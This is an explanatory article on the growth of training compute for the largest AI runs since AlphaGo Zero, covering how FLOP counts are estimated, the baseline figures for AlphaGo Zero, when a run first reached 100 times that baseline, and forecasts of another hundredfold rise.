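# How the largest AI training runs grew from AlphaGo Zero, and forecasts of another hundredfold jump within three years

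## Training compute, AlphaGo Zero and what a hundredfold jump means

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer runs it on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this for millions or even trillions of examples. Since 2012, training compute for the largest models has grown much faster than the doubling roughly every two years that Moore's law describes for computer chips.

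One of the largest training runs of the 2010s produced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the London company DeepMind announced in October 2017. That run became a baseline for measuring later ones. A run a hundred times as large is a definite event, so people can try to forecast it and later date it.

The case for counting arithmetic operations comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which names three drivers of progress in AI: better algorithms, more data and more compute. The first two are hard to track, but anyone with the right details can count operations. OpenAI chose to measure the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because it expected that number to track the power of the best models most closely. Training could spread across only so many chips at once, so a company's total computing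 power was a poor guide to the size of its largest run.

### Operations and petaflop/s-days

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, which OpenAI counts as two FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, uses the same rule on its methods page, *Estimation*. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Multiplying a chip's speed in FLOP/s by the seconds it runs gives the total FLOP.

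OpenAI plotted its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. The company likened it to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time. OpenAI estimated from the chips used and the days of training that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or a little over eight minutes of work for a machine running at one petaflop/s.

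A FLOP count doesn't reflect how precise the numbers are. Epoch AI notes that models from before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers. Later models often use lower-precision numbers, which chips can process faster. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI adjusts its counts for this, so part of any long-run rise in FLOP comes from switching to lower-precision operations.

The choice of what to count is also a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, and includes the compute used to train any existing base model the developer built on. It records later fine-tuning in a separate column. It leaves out trial runs, abandoned experiments and the compute used to serve users once the model is finished. These omissions are large. The headline finding of a March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is that final training runs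 make up only a minority of companies' spending on compute for research and development. A company's research compute can therefore grow a hundredfold even if no single training run does.

### AlphaGo Zero and its place on the chart

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo Lee defeated the Go professional Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Lee had begun by learning from human games. DeepMind announced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, on 18 October 2017. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis 2017).

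*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's training procedure. A single neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores possible continuations, running the network on each new position it reaches, and produces better move probabilities than the network's initial ones. The program uses these improved probabilities to pick moves for both sides until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its own move probabilities come closer to those from the search and its win estimate comes closer to the actual outcome. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the process repeats.

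This loop takes a lot of compute, almost all of which goes into generating games for the network to learn from. According to the paper, DeepMind's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 search steps before every move. If a game lasts some 200 moves, that comes to about 1.6 trillion calls to the network. The parameter updates used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions in all. Each of those positions took roughly three times as much compute as a plain call, so the updates still used far less compute than the games.

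The program from that run beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a second instance, with a network twice as deep, for about 40 days and 29 million games. This longer run has a claim to the training compute record. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten the strongest human professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee needed 48. These figures, also from the paper, cover only the chips used to choose moves during a match. Estimating AlphaGo Zero's training compute from four chips would give a figure that is far too low.

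AlphaGo Zero became a yardstick in May 2018, when OpenAI published a chart titled "AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero: 300,000x increase in compute". The chart showed well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. OpenAI fitted a line to them with a doubling time of 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold rise over the same period. (OpenAI's original wording, preserved on the site of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law and gave a twelvefold rise.) AlphaGo Zero was near the top of the chart, at around 1,800 petaflop/s-days according to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, which converts to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI also plotted AlphaZero, a closely related successor, but it named AlphaGo Zero in the title, and other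 writers adopted that as their reference point. Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, treated AlphaGo Zero as the largest experiment to date and asked how long growth at that pace could last.

AlphaGo Zero is an awkward baseline because it used far more compute than most other models of its time. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) catalogued every model they could find above 10^23 FLOP. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first two, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model, and nothing of similar size followed until Google's language model Meena in 2020. A run at 100 times AlphaGo Zero is therefore more than a thousand times as large as anything before the two AlphaGo programs. AlphaGo Zero also used about 23 times as much compute as the largest of OpenAI's worked examples, a machine translation system that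 took 79 petaflop/s-days. A hundredfold rise from a more typical 2017 model would have come sooner.

Training compute is only one input to an AI system's ability, so a hundredfold rise in compute does not mean a hundredfold rise in ability, however one measures it. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, a program from the same family, reached AlphaGo Zero's level of play a year later with an eighth of the compute. In 2018, OpenAI held that more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance, at least in many domains, and often complements better algorithms.

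### Three questions, and two meanings of a second jump

With AlphaGo Zero as the baseline, the growth of the largest runs comes down to three questions:

1. When did a training run first pass 100 times AlphaGo Zero?
2. Did a second hundredfold jump follow within three years of that crossing?
3. Will a hundredfold jump occur in the three years from now, between late 2026 and late 2029?

All of them concern the record run, meaning the run with the highest estimated training compute up to a given date. The record covers only known runs whose compute can be estimated. Rahman and colleagues found many models whose developers had released too little information for an estimate, and they could not rule out large models that laboratories had never announced. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2018 that companies might already be running training at AlphaGo Zero's scale inside their products.

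The baseline for the forecast hundredfold jump is the record training run at the start of the three years, not AlphaGo Zero. A run far larger than AlphaGo Zero's in 2017 may be only modestly larger than the 2026 record.

A "second hundredfold jump" could mean a run 100 times as large as the first run to reach 100 times AlphaGo Zero, or a run 10,000 times as large as AlphaGo Zero. The two meanings match only if the earlier run was exactly 100 times as large as AlphaGo Zero. Runs that break a threshold usually overshoot it, which makes the first meaning stricter. If the earlier run was 150 times as large as AlphaGo Zero, for example, the first meaning would require a run 15,000 times as large as AlphaGo Zero, so a run at 12,000 times would count only under the second.

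Errors in the compute estimates also affect the two marks differently. The mark at 10,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute depends entirely on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, so halving that estimate halves the mark. The other mark, set at 100 times the first run to pass the original hundredfold threshold, depends on the estimate for that run, and AlphaGo Zero's figure matters only for identifying which run it was. Anyone who claims that a second jump has or has not happened should state which mark they are using and the estimate behind it.

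### How fast is a hundredfold in three years?

If the training compute of the record run grows by a constant factor g each year, it grows by a factor of g^3 in three years. A hundredfold jump in that time needs g^3 = 100, so compute has to grow about 4.64-fold a year.

Many sources give a doubling time instead. A hundredfold rise takes about 6.64 doublings (2^6.64 ≈ 100), so over 36 months it requires one doubling about every 5.4 months. For any other rate, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, where g is the annual growth factor and ln is the natural logarithm.

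| Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Increase over three years | Time to a hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (two-year doubling) | 24 months | 2.8x | 13.3 years |
| 4 | 6.0 months | 64x | 3.3 years |
| 4.64 | 5.4 months | 100x | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 125x | 2.9 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 216x | 2.6 years |

The disputed growth rates are those from 4x to 6x a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from 4x to 6x. In 2024, its *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary. A hundredfold jump in three years requires 4.64x a year, which lies inside both ranges. Over three years, growth of 4x a year would make the largest runs 64 times larger, and 6x a year would make them 216 times larger.

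Some sources measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a hundredfold jump is two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, lists growth of 5x a year as a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, growth over three years is 2.1 orders of magnitude, just over the two required. Small errors in the yearly factor compound over three years, so a factor 10% higher gives a total increase 33% higher.

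The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the record for training compute rises in steps. It stays flat until someone does a larger run, and then it may jump tenfold or more, as it did with the AlphaGo programs. If the three years start just after a jump, the record can rise less than a hundredfold even if the underlying trend is 5x a year. A slower trend may be enough if the period starts just before a jump.

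## Estimating how much compute a training run used

Many developers do not publish a FLOP count for their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can count the operations in the model and multiply by the number of times the training run performed them, or they can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. OpenAI used both methods for its 2018 chart, and Epoch AI uses both for its database. Both organisations prefer the first method, because the second usually requires guessing what share of their peak speed the chips reached.

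### Counting the operations in the model

The count starts from a forward pass, in which the network turns one example into an output. Each connection in the network costs one multiply-add, or about two FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. For each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass did, so a full training step costs roughly three forward passes. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts this into a formula, in which an epoch is one complete pass through the training data:

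training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute by counting operations. One forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, or 1.5 billion FLOP, and including the backward pass triples that. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which brings the total to 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI gave 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it used less rounded inputs.

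For language models there is a shortcut. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in a standard model nearly every parameter takes part in one multiply-add per token. That makes two FLOP per parameter for the forward pass and six for the whole training step:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days.

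The shortcut is inaccurate when a model's operations are not proportional to its parameters. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models follow, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The model has 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% higher. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, since a lookup needs no arithmetic. These tables are a much smaller share of a model the size of GPT-3. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the parameter count should include only the active ones. The shortcut also omits part of the computation that compares tokens with one another, and this part grows with the length of the text.

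### Multiplying chips, speed and time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

The AlexNet paper reports five to six days of training on two GTX 580 graphics chips. For its estimate, OpenAI used 5.5 days, a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and 33% utilisation. Multiplying these for both chips gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which is within 10% of the direct count.

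Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves. It falls well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large distributed runs at 30–50%, but cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's language model LaMDA. Assuming 50% instead of 30% raises a compute estimate by two-thirds.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The chips in Epoch AI's sample for 2021 had an average peak of 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 3.7 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers. An estimator who assumes the wrong format can therefore be off by more than a factor of five, whereas counting the model's operations avoids this error.

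Most disagreements between estimates are smaller. OpenAI reported that training its image model Image GPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, assumed 100 trillion and 33% and published 6.5 × 10^21, although those inputs give 7.1 × 10^21.

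Misreading a hardware description causes larger errors. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, an early forum estimate was 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 600 agents that each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs. Lyzhov used figures from a later DeepMind paper, 12 agents, 44 days and 32 TPUs, and got 2.0 × 10^23. A reader then cut that to 6 × 10^22, pointing out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold several chips each. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, although nobody had disputed the formula.

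When developers publish enough detail for both methods, the results are usually close. OpenAI gave both for five of its worked examples, in petaflop/s-days:

| Model | Counting operations | Chips and time | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
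| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

Epoch AI ran the same comparison on a few models and found differences of at most a factor of 1.7. These are favourable cases, because the comparison only works for models whose developers disclosed the design, data and hardware.

### AlphaGo Zero worked in full

DeepMind's *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero contains nearly everything needed for a direct count of the compute used in its longer training run, which lasted 40 days. Each search step, or simulation, normally ends with one forward pass of the network on a new position.

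The network's design, which Silver and colleagues specify layer by layer, determines how much compute that forward pass takes. A Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points. A typical layer computes 256 numbers for every point, each from 256 numbers at the point itself and at each of its eight neighbours. That takes 361 × 256 × 9 × 256, or 213 million multiply-adds. The 40-block network has 78 such layers, for a total of 16.6 billion multiply-adds, or 33 billion FLOP. The first layer and the output layers add only about 0.1%.

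The language-model shortcut would underestimate the compute here by a factor of about 360 because the network reuses the same parameters at every point on the board. The network has about 46 million parameters, and two FLOP for each would give only 92 million FLOP per forward pass.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Self-play games | 29 million |
| Moves per game (assumed) | 200 |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 |
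| Network evaluations | 9.3 × 10^12 |
| FLOP per evaluation | 3.3 × 10^10 |
| Self-play compute | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

There is no factor of three in this table, because playing a game needs only forward passes.

The least certain input is the average game length, which the paper doesn't state. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a 2018 blog post, assumed 211 moves, which would raise the total to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind let the program resign lost games to save compute but played 10% of games to the end as a check, and a game could run to 722 moves. An average of 150 moves would give 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 250 would give 3.9 × 10^23. The count may also be slightly high because the 40-day run used a transposition table, which stores positions that different move orders can reach, so some simulations may not have needed a fresh evaluation.

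As in the three-day run, the parameter updates used little of the compute. DeepMind made 3.1 million updates on 2,048 positions each, or 6.3 billion positions in total. At the equivalent of three forward passes per position, that comes to 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.2% of the self-play total. The share is so small because self-play took 1,600 network evaluations to generate each position, and training used each of the roughly 5.8 billion positions only about once on average.

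DeepMind also tested the network after every 1,000 updates by playing 400 games against the best earlier version. That makes 1.2 million extra games, which add about 4%.

The known hardware figures are consistent with this. *Zero performance*, a message on a mailing list for Go programmers, compares the 64 graphics chips DeepMind used for the updates with an estimated 1,500 or more TPUs for self-play. It also calculates that a single consumer graphics card would take 4.5 hours to do 1,000 updates and 8.5 days to play the 400 test games that followed. For AlphaZero, the Chessprogramming Wiki lists 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 for training the network.

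The second method cannot give an independent check, because DeepMind did not publish the number of self-play machines. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* inferred that number for the three-day run. At 0.4 seconds per move, playing 4.9 million games of 211 moves in 72 hours would require 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 TPUs. But this calculation assumes the game length, so it can't confirm that figure.

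The three-day run used a smaller network and played fewer games, so its self-play comes to 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the longer run's total. Using this better-known run as the baseline would make every later threshold far too low.

### Published values for AlphaGo Zero

Published figures for AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by about a factor of two. The lowest is the iTnews figure from OpenAI's chart, 1,800 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. In an archived copy of OpenAI's post, the chart labels the AlphaGo Zero point but gives no value for it, and the marks on the vertical axis are a factor of 100 apart. The figure usually quoted from Epoch AI's database is 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

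A third value, about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, is between these two. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which gives this value if GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Lyzhov had added newer models to OpenAI's plot, so this is probably another reading of the same point and not a separate estimate.

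OpenAI's worked examples leave out AlphaGo Zero, so any explanation for its lower value is an inference. Counting each multiply-add as one operation would cut the 200-move total to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1,785 petaflop/s-days, very close to the reported 1,800, but OpenAI's stated rule is to count two. Using the compute figure for the smaller 20-block network for the 40-day run would have nearly the same effect. The cause may be something else, such as an assumption of shorter games, and a factor of two is within the error OpenAI claimed for its chart.

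The upper value is easier to reproduce. With 211 moves per game, self-play, test games and updates total 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI may have calculated its number differently, but the details in DeepMind's paper clearly support the upper end of the range.

| Estimate for AlphaGo Zero | FLOP | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chart, as iTnews reported it | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
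| Implied by Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Direct count, 200 moves, self-play only | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Direct count, 211 moves, with tests and updates | 3.4 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^27 |

A round baseline of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero fits the evidence best, with OpenAI's figure of 1.6 × 10^23 as the low alternative. GPT-3 used roughly the same amount of compute as AlphaGo Zero on the round baseline, or twice as much on OpenAI's figure. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is more than a hundred times OpenAI's figure, but a third short of a hundred times the round baseline.

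### Counting rules that change the answer

Even with perfect information about a training run, two people can get different totals because they count different things.

**Numerical precision.** Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI adjusts for precision, so a run that uses 8-bit numbers can count as several times as many operations as a run that uses 32-bit numbers on the same chips. For some older models, Epoch AI also counts integer operations where those performed the relevant computation.

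Epoch AI's estimates leave out failed runs and experiments, partly because developers seldom report them. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. Including the three-day run would raise the AlphaGo Zero baseline by 8%.

The line between an experiment and the training itself isn't always clear. Neural Architecture Search trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design. OpenAI counted all 12,800 of them, for a total of 22 petaflop/s-days, while a single candidate would have come to less than 0.002 petaflop/s-days.

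After pretraining a language model, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately and defines it to include any distinct phase that starts from a pretrained model, so the main figure would normally exclude this stage.

That made little difference while the stage was small. Generating an answer takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training on it takes six more. If a model generated a quarter as many tokens in this stage as it had processed in pretraining, and was trained on each once, the stage would add a third to the pretraining compute. The stage takes more compute if the developer discards many of the answers. AlphaGo Zero was an extreme case, since almost all the compute in its baseline was used to generate experience. Comparisons understate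 the growth if they include this compute for AlphaGo Zero but leave it out for a later language model.

Epoch AI includes the base model's training compute in a model's total. If a developer takes a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and uses another 10^23 to train it further, the total is 1.01 × 10^25, although the new work is only 1% of the original. Under this rule, a small amount of further training on the record model could set a new record. Epoch AI avoids this problem by leaving out fine-tuned models when it measures trends.

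### How large the errors are

OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3 for models from 2012 onwards, and only to the nearest order of magnitude for older ones. It confirmed most of its calculations with the researchers who had built the models. Epoch AI gives each entry a grade that stands for a 90% confidence interval. The last column converts the error into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year.

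| Grade | Error either way | Typical basis | Equivalent growth at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | Developer reports the compute, or nearly all the inputs | 8 months |
| Likely | factor of 10 | Some important details are ambiguous | 17 months |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | Plausible ranges stand in for unreported hardware and time | 26 months |

A hundredfold jump is the ratio of two estimates, so it is subject to the errors in both. If each estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the ratio is a factor of about 4.7 either way, or from 21-fold to 470-fold. Errors that the two estimates share, such as the same wrong assumption about utilisation, cancel out in the ratio. Shared errors are less likely when one run is a Go program from 2017 and the other is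 a language model trained on hardware that its developer never described.

### When the developer discloses nothing

Without official details, an estimator can use the second method with inputs from news reports, known chip purchases and typical practice. For example, Epoch AI would assume that Google trained on the TPU generation available that year. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which it gives as an example of a speculative entry, is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

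Another approach estimates compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects results on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. It combines the results across benchmarks, checks the method against data it held back, and considers what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

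This method estimates how much compute a model should have needed, given its scores. A developer with better algorithms or data will seem to have used more compute than it did. AlphaZero needed only an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's compute to match it, so an estimate based on playing strength alone would have been eight times too high. Epoch AI reduces the problem by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

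Estimating compute from benchmark scores is least reliable for the models most likely to hold the compute record. Scores level off near the top of a benchmark, so a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute. A record run may also fall outside the range of models with known compute, so estimating it would require extrapolation. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study the link between compute and performance, because they already assume one.

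Disclosure would remove most of this uncertainty. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked machine learning researchers to publish their compute use routinely. Researchers need only report either the total FLOP or the chips, their number format, the training time and the utilisation.

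## Dating the first run above 100 times AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, may be the first model known to have been trained with 100 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. It reaches that threshold only if AlphaGo Zero's true compute is near the bottom of the published range. If the true figure is near the top, the first was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023.

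The table compares the main runs with both ends of that range. The low baseline is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure from OpenAI's 2018 chart. The high baseline is 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which a full count from DeepMind's paper supports. The other compute figures come from Epoch AI's table of notable models.

| Run | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of low baseline | Multiple of high baseline |
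|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | October 2017 | 1.6–3.4 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Gopher (language) | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| PaLM (language) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 16 | 7.4 |
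| Minerva (mathematics) | June 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 17 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4 (language, images) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 131 | 62 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (language, images) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 313 | 147 |

Some of these runs never held the record. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, used 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP and came out two months before DeepMind's Gopher. Epoch AI also lists a Google model from September 2021, FLAN 137B, at 2.0 × 10^24, but that entry looks too high. Google built FLAN on an early version of LaMDA with the same number of parameters, and the entry for LaMDA is only 3.6 × 10^23. Minerva is Google's PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, and PaLM's original training accounts for more than nine-tenths of its total compute.

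The evidence is much better for the runs in the middle of the table than for those at the end. Google published PaLM's 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. The date depends on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for which OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no such numbers.

### A database entry that would move the date to 2019

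Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the figure usually quoted from the same database. With this baseline, the hundredfold threshold drops to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which AlphaStar passed in October 2019, two years after AlphaGo Zero.

The new figure almost certainly leaves out self-play. Counting only AlphaGo Zero's parameter updates gives 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, within about 3% of the entry. The compute figure for its successor, AlphaZero, apparently leaves out self-play too. Epoch AI lists 5,064 chips for AlphaZero, which matches the 5,000 that played games plus the 64 that trained the network, but only 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP per chip, or 36 minutes of work at a modest 10^13 FLOP/s, although DeepMind ran the training for many hours.

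Counting only the updates is defensible because it treats every model's training data as given. A language model learns from text that people have already written, and nobody counts the work of writing it. But AlphaGo Zero had no data until its chips generated some through self-play, which took more than 99% of the run's arithmetic. OpenAI's 2018 chart and the older database figure both include self-play, and the claim that AlphaGo Zero was among the largest runs of its time depends on including it. If self-play is left out, its training used less compute than AlphaGo Lee's, which Epoch AI puts at 1.9 × 10^21. The 2019 date therefore comes from a change in what the database counts.

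The entries for the other two game-playing systems may be incomplete too. AlphaStar's 384 chips are the TPUs that trained its 12 agents, 32 for each, and other hardware may have helped play the games. Counting that hardware could not make 2019 the right date, since AlphaStar would need about 145 times its listed compute to reach even the low line.

### The plateau from 2017 to 2020

For almost three years after AlphaGo Zero, the record for training compute hardly grew. Lyzhov found in early 2021 that GPT-3 had used only about 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. He counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten in the three years from 2015. If the record had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as on OpenAI's chart, it would have grown nearly 600-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

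On the high baseline, GPT-3 used slightly less training compute than AlphaGo Zero, whose record stood for almost four years. The Israeli company AI21 Labs broke it in August 2021 with Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute kept growing in most of the field during the plateau. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 eight months later, and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 in May 2020, so each model used more than 100 times as much compute as the one before. Sevilla and colleagues found that, leaving out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, record-setting runs grew about as fast after 2015 as they had between 2010 and 2015. The plateau mostly reflects how long other kinds of model took to catch up with those two runs.

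A common explanation for why those runs were so large, and why nobody exceeded them for so long, is that self-play takes an unusual amount of compute. This helps explain AlphaGo Zero's size, because without the games its training would have taken a third as much compute as GPT-2's. Self-play was also a poor route to still larger runs, because there was little reason to train a bigger Go program once one could beat every human player. But self-play's use of compute doesn't explain why companies didn't put the same amount into something else.

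Google's ownership of its chips helps to explain who could afford such a run. Google paid the cost of making and running them rather than the price a customer would pay to rent them. Every run known to have passed 10^23 FLOP before GPT-3 came from Google or from DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, and warn that all three are rough. The estimates for AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 differ more than sevenfold, even though the two runs used similar amounts of compute.

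Chip ownership doesn't explain the plateau itself, though. Google had more of its own chips in 2018 and 2019 than before, but its runs got no larger. T5-11B, its large language model of October 2019, took 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and its chatbot Meena took 1.1 × 10^23 three months later. OpenAI, which did not make its own chips, then trained GPT-3 with more compute than either.

The remaining explanation is the lack of a return on the money. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar brought publicity, which Sevilla and colleagues suggest might have justified their cost, and OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. Before GPT-3, a developer seeking $10 million or more for a single language model had no comparable product to cite. This explanation fits the timing better than the other two, but the evidence is circumstantial because no company has published the reasoning behind its budgets.

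Sevilla and colleagues list further possible causes for slow growth among the largest models between 2016 and 2022. The global chip shortage can't explain the two years before 2020, when it began, though by 2021 graphics cards in Germany and Austria were selling for up to three times the recommended price. Engineering is a better candidate. A very large model has to be split across many chips, all of which must be kept supplied with data, and few companies had the specialist teams to do this. Mistakes were also expensive to fix. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some benchmark test material in the training data, and decided that it could not afford to train the model again. Sevilla and colleagues also mention undisclosed large runs.

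### What restarted growth

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest known run grew 68-fold in 34 months. Three changes usually get the credit, and they did different jobs.

Scaling laws gave developers a reason to expect that a larger run would produce a better model. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, provided that the developer enlarges the model and its data together. Error was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a hundredfold increase in compute cuts error by about 21% (100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79). That is a small improvement for so much compute, but a developer could predict it by measuring the curve on small models before paying for a large one.

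GPT-2 had already taken about 100 times as much compute as its predecessor a year before the scaling laws appeared, so the laws can't have started the growth in language models. They made further increases easier to justify, and later work changed how developers used the compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla, released in March 2022, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used slightly less compute, 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but it was trained on far more text and performed better. This gave developers good reason to use extra compute for training on more data as well as for adding parameters.

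Clusters also grew. The big language models of 2019 typically trained on about 500 chips, while Epoch AI lists 10,000 for GPT-3, 6,144 for PaLM, 25,000 for GPT-4 and 57,000 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But chip numbers account for only a small part of the rise in training compute. GPT-4 used 2.5 times as many chips as GPT-3, and each of its A100s had about 2.5 times the peak speed of GPT-3's V100s. Together these explain about a sixfold increase, and longer training and better utilisation explain the remaining factor of 11.

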